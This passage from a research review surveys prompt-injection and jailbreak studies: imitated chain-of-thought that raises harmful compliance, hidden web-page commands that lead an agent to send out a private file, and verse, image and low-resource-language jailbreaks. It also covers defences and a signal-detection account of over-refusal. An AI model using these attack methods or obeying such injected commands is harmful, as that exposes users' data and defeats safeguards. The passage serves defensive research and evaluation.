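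### From confusion to attack success

To find out whether the confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues added text that imitated a model's own reasoning to the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark. They tested six OpenAI models, including three sizes of GPT-5. These models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the unaltered requests. With the imitation reasoning, the rate rose to 17–52% for the GPT-5 models and over 80% for the other OpenAI models. Three models from Chinese developers gave harmful answers to 74–92% of the altered requests.

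The style of the added text mattered far more than its argument. The average success rate was 60% with an absurd justification and 63% with a plausible one. Rewording the same argument in normal prose reduced the average from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, smoothing out only the clipped sentence structure more than halved the success rate.

The probe's CoTness scores followed the same pattern. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitation reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the reworded version. Across all 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Pooling the two versions accounts for part of that difference, since the imitations had both higher CoTness and a higher success rate than the reworded texts.

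A second, better-controlled experiment tested prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated who was speaking. They measured the Userness of only the command, not the framing. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

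Userness also predicted success after the researchers controlled for which speaker the framing named. In their logistic regression, the coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of success by *e*<sup>0.601</sup>, or about 1.8. This correlation may not be causal, since a framing might raise Userness and separately make the model more obedient.

The probe results may also explain why some models neglect their system prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, the earliest tokens scored close to 100% Systemness whether or not they had system tags, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the 100th token scored about 5%. The model seems to identify the operator largely by position. In 160 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which one the model would follow (AUC 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1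 is perfect). The number of tokens in the prompt was a weaker predictor (AUC 0.59).

### How models resist anyway

Most of the simple injections in these experiments failed, which would be surprising if the tags had little effect on the models. A fake user command in a web page, without imitation reasoning, succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the user over tool output every time.

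Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by identifying its true source or by recognising a known attack, and that current models rely on recognition. This would explain why the imitation reasoning raised the hidden command's success rate to 56–70%. They expect further safety training to teach models to detect this attack too, but with drawbacks. A model that learns to distrust anything resembling reasoning must also distrust its own, and treating every request to upload a file as suspicious will lead it to refuse real users.

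A possible third route is for the model to check whether a request serves the task it is working on. If the task is to summarise a web page, a request to send off a private file doesn't serve it, whoever seems to be asking. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains models to check requests against the user's task. Six attacks that adapted to the defence had average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested, and none reached 10% on either model.

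It is also uncertain how far the probe results apply to the largest commercial models, which outsiders cannot probe. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the link between confusion and attack success comes from the smallest of them. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so models do not always share weaknesses.

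### Marking instructions and data

The simplest remedy is to mark untrusted text more clearly in the prompt. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that *Spotlighting*, a method from 2024, cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Its developers warned, however, that an attacker who knows a fixed mark can imitate it. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) found smaller reductions for several defences of this type on Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time with no defence and between 10.9% and 30.9% with one.

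Other researchers put the mark into the model's representation of each token, where an attacker cannot type it. A model begins by converting every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" normally has the same embedding in a user's instruction as in a web page. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this by splitting the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by 90 degrees:

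(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the relations among the data tokens, but it makes those tokens recognisable from the first layer. The researchers then fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure how well the models separate instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 points, while the models remained about as useful as before.

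The attack success rate fell by less than those scores might suggest. It dropped from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The comparison models already had special tokens and a written explanation marking the data, so ASIDE improved on a reasonable baseline. ASIDE also provides causal evidence, which a correlation with Userness cannot. When the researchers gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often.

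The software must already have a way to identify which text is data. An email program has one, but a chat assistant does not when a user types "Translate this into Spanish:" and pastes a note into the same message. Zverev and colleagues exclude that case and conversations of more than one turn.

A mark at the input may also fade as the model processes the text. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a learned vector for each token's privilege level at every layer, which increases the parameter count of an eight-billion-parameter model by only 0.005%. Attacks that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often against this design than against models with marks only at the input.

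Zhang, Huang and Gu also limit how much the model attends to untrusted text. Attention is the step in which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Their version adds a term that depends on the sources of the two tokens:

*a*<sub>ij</sub> = (*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub>) / √*d* + *B*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>)

The first part is the usual score for how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. In the second part, *r* is a token's source, and *B* starts out strongly negative when a token from the user or the assistant draws on untrusted text. They report that attacks from four sets almost never succeeded and that the model was about as useful in general as the original.

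Their training data made the task easier than it would be in practice by labelling only the injected words as untrusted and treating the surrounding document as permitted text. A real application can't identify which words are malicious, so it would have to label the whole web page as untrusted, and the model might then fail to use the page that the user wanted it to read. The usefulness test used 805 general requests, which would not reveal this failure.

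Other defences have the same weakness. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 of them and found that most cannot support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. It also found that 33 need extra computation, 8 require a different prompt structure, and 4 require replacing the model. Separating instructions from data does not help against a page that misinforms the model without giving it instructions.

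### Enforcing permissions outside the model

All these marks depend on the model's having learned what to do with them, and it may have learned imperfectly. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give this objection a mathematical form. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and someone tries to identify the source from the model's internal representation. The lowest possible error rate is

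½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At 0.98, even the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every possible rewording of an attack. They conclude that no defence within an ordinary model can be perfect.

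The proof concerns guarantees and gives little information about how often attacks succeed. It also assumes that the representations overlap, which ASIDE prevents at the input. With ASIDE, a probe at the input could identify the source of every token without error, yet the model still obeyed some injections. Even in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could reliably tell instructions from data after several layers. Encoding the source is therefore not enough, because the model must also have learned to act on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can practically build a model that provably does so.

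One defence is to have software outside the model check each action the model proposes against a list of permissions. The software can then block an email to an unapproved address even if the model attributes the request to the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system of this type. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, succeeded 2.6% of the time. Against defences inside the model, adaptive attacks have raised success rates from near zero to over 90%. Progent does use a language model to update its permissions, so it still depends partly on a model that prompts can mislead.

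The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8% in a simulated messaging service and from 56.3% to 28.5% in a simulated office. The agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Permissions also control only actions. They can block the actions of an agent that has mistaken a web page for its user, but when a chat model mistakes a user's imitation for its own reasoning, the harm is in the reply and there may be no action to block. Software can check the reply if the text to look for is known in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a check of its replies in ordinary code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can't reliably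 catch a harmful explanation, because the explanation has no fixed wording to match.

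## Unfamiliar and overloaded formats

A long or strangely arranged prompt can keep a model from applying its safety training. People sometimes say that such a prompt makes the model "forget" its training, but this can't literally happen, because what the model learned is in its weights and a prompt doesn't change them. The rules in a system prompt, however, are ordinary text, so a model can overlook them in a long input.

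### Too much work or too little training

One explanation is that these formats overload the model. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and each attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it draws on. If a prompt requires the model to decode a text, rearrange it and answer in a special layout, less capacity may remain for detecting that the request is harmful.

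The rival explanation is mismatched generalization, in which the model reads the odd format easily but never learned to refuse in it.

If these prompts work by overloading the model, attackers will need harder prompts as models grow more capable. Letting the model reason first should also help it resist them, because every token of reasoning adds computation. If the prompts work because of gaps in the safety data, more capable models may do worse because they can read more formats that the safety training doesn't cover, at least until developers add those formats.

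The explanations also make different predictions about complexity. If overload is the cause, the effect should grow with the amount of work the prompt requires, even when every part of the prompt is familiar. If mismatched generalization is the cause, success depends on whether the format is rare in the safety data, however demanding it is. Extra complexity can also make the attack fail if the model can no longer work out what the prompt asks.

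### One request in several structures

A test of format is fair only if the reformatted request still means the same thing. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) makes this a formal requirement. It pairs each prompt in one structure with a prompt in another that has the same core meaning and is equally harmful. A system is safe with respect to that pairing if a safe response to either prompt guarantees a safe response to the other. The requirement of equal meaning rules out many attacks based on competing objectives, since a persuasive story changes the prompt's meaning.

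The researchers disguised requests with a simple word code and sent each as one message or split across several. They also put text into one image or spread it over several, and translated English requests into Welsh and Tamil, which are rare in web text. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Averaged over all models, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent as a single message and 24.1% when split into several. The gap was wider for images, where the rates were 16.4% and 28.4%. Even when the average rates are close, the two formats can succeed on very different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split into several messages and 8.3% only as a single message.

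These rates count as a success any answer that scored above zero on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, so they include many weak successes. GPT-4o's highest rate in the English image tests was 50%, for coded text spread over several images, but its average score on those prompts was only 0.20.

Harder formats did not always make attacks more effective. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 72% of requests shown as text in a single plain image, but to only 30% when the text was spread over several images. Models understood 44.8% of requests typed in Welsh or Tamil, but only 2.8% of those shown in images. The image attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time in these languages and 22.4% of the time in English, apparently because the format was too difficult for the models to understand.

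One of the Welsh results is hard to believe. GPT-4o supposedly gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests in a single image, although it correctly interpreted fewer than 4% of such images. At least one of those measurements must be unreliable, or they must come from very different samples.

### Rewriting a prompt before answering it

If models refuse plain requests more reliably, a developer can convert requests in unusual formats into plain ones. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this in three steps.

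1. A model rewrites the prompt and any images as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The assistant answers the rewritten instruction.
3. If the assistant refuses, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the assistant answers the original prompt.

In tests on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o, the guardrail cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%. GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering. Refusals of harmless requests in the same formats rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filtering toolkit from Nvidia, cut attack success to 7% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 42%.

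Without a guardrail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to only 13% of the attacks in these formats, but it also refused 69% of the harmless requests. Across the six models tested, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to refuse more harmless requests, though with so few models this could be due to chance.

The guardrail can require three model responses instead of one. An attacker who knew about it could also write a prompt that targets the rewriting step. The test used attacks that had worked on an unprotected model.

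The success of rewriting the prompts doesn't show why the attacks worked. GPT-4o could evidently decode many of the prompts, since it rewrote them in plain English, which seems to support mismatched generalization as the explanation. But rewriting also gives the model one task at a time, which should help just as much if the attacks worked by overloading it.

### Requests in verse

Verse is a useful test because a poem is an unusual way to make a request but does not have to involve codes or extra tasks. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested verse on 25 models from nine companies. A later study by the same group, Icaro Lab, tested 31 models on other literary forms. The Indian Express appears to have merged the two studies when it reported that researchers in Italy had used poetic language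 to trick 31 AI systems.

Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit harmful instruction. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons, an industry consortium, into verse. Each model received every prompt once, as a single message, with the provider's default safety settings. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

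| Model | Hand-written poems | MLCommons requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 75% | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75% | 5.3% | 39.0% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
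| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The last two columns are the better evidence because they compare the same requests in prose and in verse. The hand-written poems have no matching prose results, and each poem accounts for five percentage points of the result. Every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to answer when the requests were in verse, so the effect is widespread but far from uniform.

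Three open models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the majority decided. All three were also among the models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted verse. People checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the human and model judgments but give no figure. They call their success rates a probable lower bound. That is doubtful, because they also note that model judges tend to overcount unsafe answers, and their criteria counted compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the answer gave no instructions. If the judges made the same errors on prose and verse, those errors would not create the gap between the two, but an answer to a metaphor may be harder to classify.

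One of the researchers told the German broadcaster DW that it was still unclear why poetry was so effective. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a commentary on the study, attributes the effect to mismatched generalization, in which a poem's improbable wording takes a request outside what safety training covered.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examines why one model, Qwen3-14B, gave harmful answers to 46.9% of requests written in verse but 10.4% of those in prose. The researchers took 30 matched pairs and removed poetic devices such as rhyme and alliteration from the poems, or added them to the prose. No single device explained the effect. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems, while adding it to the prose produced harmful answers to 7 requests that the model had refused.

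In those seven cases, however, the rhyme itself was not responsible. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that typically trigger refusals with synonyms. Moving the harmful terms from the prose versions into the poems consistently changed whether the model gave a harmful answer. Much of the effect may therefore come from the absence of those words. Like the grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues tested, verse can remove a cue that refusal depends on.

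Sorokoletova and colleagues also found that the model's attention patterns could be used to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but were much less useful for predicting whether the answer would be safe. The model's unsafe answers are therefore unlikely to result from a failure to recognise poems. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so this comparison does not rule out overload.

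Metaphor also brings these prompts closer to real ambiguity than the other formats. A poem can have a harmless literal reading and a harmful figurative one, and a model might base its refusal decision on the first and its answer on the second. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because taking out the harmful words both creates the literal reading and removes a learned cue for refusal. Each hand-written poem also ends with an explicit instruction, which makes such a split less likely.

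### Capability and susceptibility

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted verse better than larger ones from the same company. They suggest that a small model may fail to understand the metaphor or may refuse unusual inputs. Their results show smaller models doing better in only some families. GPT-5 answered more of the converted verse than GPT-5 nano did, but gpt-oss-120b answered less of it than the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Grok 4 also resisted slightly better than Grok 4 Fast, although the paper lists the Grok family as an example of smaller models doing better. On the hand-written poems, the much-cited difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano is two poems out of 20.

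In the newer study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) also found no consistent pattern. They rewrote harmful requests in five literary or scholarly styles and asked 31 models to interpret the resulting texts. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 30.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Among the Claude models, the rates were 9.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 15.6% for Opus 4.6 and 25.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 73.2%, lower than the 81.0% of Gemini 3 Flash.

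Mixed results make sense if capability affects only part of the process. The success rate of an encoded request can be written as

success rate = *d* × *a*

where *d* is the share of prompts the model decodes and *a* is the share of those decoded prompts to which it gives a harmful answer. Greater capability raises *d*. Better safety training lowers *a*, and its effect may be larger or smaller than the effect of capability.

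Broomfield and colleagues' results for single-message requests show that the overall success rate can stay low despite a high *a* if *d* is low. When they asked for a normal reply, the success rate was 21.7% overall and 22.9% among prompts the model understood. When they asked for a reply in a letter code, the overall rate was similar, at 20.2%, but the rate among understood prompts was 38.6%. If every success required understanding, the models understood about 95% of the prompts in the first case and 52% in the second. A model that could decode all the prompts but was no better at refusing would therefore give harmful answers almost twice as often when asked for a coded reply.

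This supports the idea that capability can expose a gap in safety training, but developers can also close it. In July 2026 tests that included text encodings, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among the combinations it tried on two of the strongest models available.

### Where overload remains possible

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) make the strongest claim for overload. They argue that a prompt combining several demanding but compatible tasks can saturate a model's ability to maintain its instruction hierarchy. However, they used only one model and 70 prompts, and had no equally demanding prompt in a familiar format for comparison, so their study does not separate overload from other explanations. They also explain the result by mismatched generalization.

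Galisai and colleagues' results raise the same problem on a larger scale. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. All five models tested in both this study and the verse study failed more often in this one. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 8.9% with converted verse to 55.6% with the new prompts, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.6% to 25.5%. The new prompts added an analytical task, which could overload a model, but they also used less familiar styles and gave the model a second goal. Galisai and colleagues intended them to exploit both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They also told their judges to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, which probably inflated the new rates.

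There is a little evidence that reasoning helps, as the overload explanation predicts. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, gave harmful answers to 39.0% of the prompts converted into verse, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K2. But the hand-written poems succeeded equally often against both models. The models also differ in training, and reasoning could help a model recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form even if the model was never short of capacity.

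A better test would vary familiarity and workload separately. Researchers could fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests in a demanding format until the format was familiar, then add work without changing the format. The drop in the model's accuracy on harmless questions presented in the same way would measure the workload. If harmful answers became more common as accuracy fell, overload would be the better explanation. If the model kept refusing, the original failure probably occurred because the safety data didn't cover the format.

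For simple formats, the existing evidence favours mismatched generalization over overload. Turning a command into a conditional question gives the model almost no extra work, yet it can defeat refusal. In Klerings and colleagues' experiment, training on refusals in more varied forms removed most of that effect. The missing vocabulary in verse and the failure of requests that models can't read also fit mismatched generalization better. For prompts that combine an unfamiliar style with several tasks, the evidence can't yet show whether the model has too much to do or never learned to refuse in that setting.

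## Requests whose purpose is unclear

The purpose of a request can be unclear even when the request is short, grammatical and in a familiar format, as with the earlier question about opening a filing cabinet without its key.

When a sentence is ambiguous, its two readings call for different answers, and an honest user will say which one they meant. But a dual-use request calls for the same answer whoever sends it, so a model that tells an owner how to open a lock also tells a burglar who types the same words. The burglar can word his request clearly, because he only needs the model to understand it and assume the more likely purpose.

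### When an answer is worth the risk

One way to decide is to weigh what an answer does for everyone who might send the request. Let *p* be the share of them who intend harm, *B* the benefit of helping one honest user, and *L* the loss from helping one malicious user. If refusing counts as zero, the model should answer only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

or, rearranged, if *p* is less than *B* / (*B* + *L*). When *B* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The model should then refuse a request even if 97 of every 100 people who send it are honest.

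For most requests, *L* is much smaller and the threshold much higher. Nobody can measure *B* and *L* precisely, and a language model doesn't do this calculation before it replies. The rule is still useful as a standard, because it shows that refusing a request can be correct when the possible harm is grave, even if most of the people making it are honest.

An attacker can't change what he intends, but he can lower the model's estimate of *p*. Suppose 10% of the people who ask a certain question intend harm. With the same *B* and *L*, the expected value of answering is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the model should refuse. Suppose also that 40% of honest users mention that they teach a class on the subject, while only 5% of malicious users do. Among requests with that remark, the share of malicious ones is

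(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 1.4%

This is below the 2% threshold, so the remark is enough to justify an answer.

An attacker who discovers this will add the remark, since he loses nothing by doing so. If every malicious user added it, 22% of the requests containing it would come from malicious users, and the remark would become grounds for suspicion. A model trained before attackers began adding it would still treat it as evidence that a request is harmless.

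### How models judge purpose

Small changes in wording can change the purpose a model infers. In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) lightly reworded harmful requests and asked four models why someone would send them. The possible answers were to do harm, to gain general knowledge, or to guard against the harm. The models chose harm 99% to 100% of the time for the original requests, but general knowledge 94% to 99% of the time for 100 reworded ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models gave harmful answers because they misjudged the intent.

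A multiple-choice test can't quite establish that. A model that picks the likeliest of three purposes may still assign a 10% chance to harm, which is five times the threshold in the example above. A full reply could therefore be the wrong decision even if "general knowledge" is the right answer about the purpose. It would be better to ask the model for its estimate of *p*, or whether a full answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

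Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to decide whether to refuse. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for exactly the same information. An answer could do the same harm in both cases. The only difference was the evidence about the user, which came from the user's own wording.

### One task with different purposes

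*OpenSafeIntent* tests this more systematically, with 115 sets of seven prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the task and level of detail stayed the same within each set. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and judged that about 98% of the dual-use prompts could plausibly serve both a legitimate and a harmful purpose. The prompts cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and hazardous substances, and six kinds of task, including explanation and troubleshooting.

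The researchers tested 20 models and counted how often each was safe on all three versions of a task. Models with similar average safety over single prompts can differ widely on this measure. Suppose a model answers 100 sets of three prompts and 30 of its 300 answers are unsafe, so its average safety is 90%. If the unsafe answers are concentrated in ten sets, the model is safe throughout the other 90, but if each is in a different set, it is safe throughout only 70. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on whole sets more often.

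Safety also depended on the kind of task. Models responded most safely to requests for plans and procedures, which look risky, and considerably less safely to requests for explanations and troubleshooting. An explanation of why something fails can reveal as much as a list of steps, and it looks less like an instruction.

The benchmark also scores each answer's utility, which is its helpfulness from 0 to 1, or 0 if the answer is unsafe. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the dual-use prompts, at 0.63, and the average was 0.48. Most of the lost utility came from unsafe answers, and little from excessive caution. The models hardly ever refused dual-use prompts outright, and when a model was safe on both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one.

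To test stability, the researchers compared each model's answers to the five wordings of every dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the answers were mixed for the remaining 25%. An attacker who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe answer to about 47% of the requests.

Some of the mixed results may be due to chance rather than wording. The researchers ran most of the models through commercial services at the default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers. A model with a 6% chance of an unsafe answer on every try, whatever the wording, would give mixed results on about 27% of the requests. Repeating one wording five times would show how much of the instability is due to chance. The researchers ran a few open models without random sampling, so this kind of chance can't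 explain those models' mixed results.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which helped to filter the prompts, also graded the answers, including its own. On a sample of answers to dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while one person's ratings typically differed from the other raters' average by 0.56. Most of the model's difference was a consistent bias of −0.71, which would mean that it rated the answers as less harmful than people did. If so, the true rate of unsafe answers is probably higher than the reported one.

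The researchers also tested whether the models had failed to detect the risk. They showed each dual-use prompt that had produced an unsafe answer to the same model again and asked whether the prompt called for full, limited or no help. Sometimes the model chose full help, so it had apparently missed the risk. Other times it recommended limits that its own answer had not followed. Both results were common, and GPT-5.4 more often recommended limits.

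An unclear purpose explains an unsafe answer only if the model failed to detect the risk. If the model could identify the need for a limited answer when asked directly how much help was appropriate, its unsafe answer resembles the failure Zhao and colleagues found, in which models detected harm but answered anyway. However, that question may itself prompt a model to consider safety, so the test probably overstates how often the models had detected the risk while answering.

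### Requests near the boundary

A model's average score also depends on how hard the test is. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for requests that a model handles correctly about half the time. They borrow a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each request a difficulty *β*:

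probability of handling the request correctly = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

To build the scales, the researchers combined plain requests with features that make them harder to handle. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered each combination 40 times. The researchers kept a combination if at least one model handled it correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 299 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusals. Each group has its own scale, on which zero is the average ability of the nine models.

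They then placed five models from other families on the two scales.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | +3.60 | −2.20 |
| phi-4 | +2.19 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +1.78 | −1.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.02 | +0.46 |
| granite-4.1-8b | +0.30 | −0.54 |

A test of harmful requests alone would rank Falcon first. According to the formula, at a difficulty of zero it would refuse 97% of harmful requests but answer only 10% of harmless ones. Much of its apparent safety could therefore come from refusing almost anything that looks risky. Such refusals can't explain every difference in the table, since on both scales phi-4 did better than its reasoning version and Olmo did better than Granite.

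Falcon's score is also the least certain. It scored +4.91 for refusing harmful requests on a quick version of the test, which uses only some of the requests, and +3.60 on the full set. Adding 47 new requests written to be near Falcon's boundary lowered the score to +3.28. All three estimates are well above the range of the nine reference models.

Wang and colleagues checked the scales by leaving out one reference model at a time. The order of difficulty barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978 on these two scales, though the estimates for a few individual requests changed a great deal. OpenSafeIntent measured a different kind of stability, because on these scales a paraphrase would count as a new request with its own difficulty.

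An attacker can exploit a request near the refusal boundary by repeating it without changing the wording. If a model refuses a harmful request half the time and each try is independent, five tries will produce at least one answer 97% of the time. The harmful requests in this test include known jailbreak techniques as well as requests with unclear purposes, so the scores reflect how well a model's refusals hold up in general. All the models tested are fairly small, and current flagship models could behave differently.

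### Judging better or refusing more

When a model refuses more harmful requests than before, its developer may have improved its judgement or only made it more cautious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain decisions, separates the two. In this theory, the model gives each request a score for how dangerous it seems and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless requests are assumed to form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread.

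Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Two measures follow:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discriminability, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well the model's refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Response bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A lower value means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

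Suppose a developer retrains a model with these results.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| After retraining | 98% | 33% | 2.49 | −0.81 |

The share of harmful requests that the model answers has fallen from 5% to 2%, but *d*′ has not changed, so this is a smaller gain in safety than it appears. The developer could have had the same result by lowering the threshold, which would have made the model refuse a third of harmless requests.

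The change might still be right. If *p* is now the share of all incoming requests that are harmful, the decision rule implies that the best threshold is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*B* / (*pL*)] / *d*′

With *p* = 10%, *B* = 1, *L* = 50 and *d*′ = 2.49, *c* is −0.69. The model should then refuse about 97% of harmful requests and 29% of harmless ones. If *d*′ were 4, it would refuse 99% of harmful requests and only 6% of harmless ones at the best threshold. Refusing this many harmless requests can therefore be correct when a model discriminates poorly, and only better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error.

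When honest and malicious users send the same dual-use request in identical words, a model cannot tell them apart from the text alone. It must refuse both groups at the same rate, so *d*′, which measures how well it separates them, is zero for that request. A separate classifier trained to detect intent would face the same limit if it read only those words. Either would need other information, such as the earlier conversation or who the user is.

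### What system prompts change

Operators often add instructions to a model's system prompt to make it safer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the effect of such instructions by sending the same requests to 13 models under different system prompts. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, including instructions to prioritise answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for what to do when unsure.

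The average *c* was 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing. All 13 models had a lower *c* with the prompts that emphasised refusing. At a *d*′ of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones.

The effect on *d*′ was smaller and varied more between models. Average *d*′ was 2.46 with the prompts that emphasised answering and 2.25 with those that told the model to rely on evidence. This difference of 0.21 affects the refusal rates less than the 0.25 change in *c*, because a change in *d*′ moves *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) by half its size, while a change in *c* moves both by the full amount.

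More explicit instructions had a similar effect. From the vaguest prompts to the most explicit, *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d*′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. An operator who writes a clearer safety prompt can therefore expect the model to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but to get little better at telling them apart. Most of the variation in *d*′ came from the choice of model.

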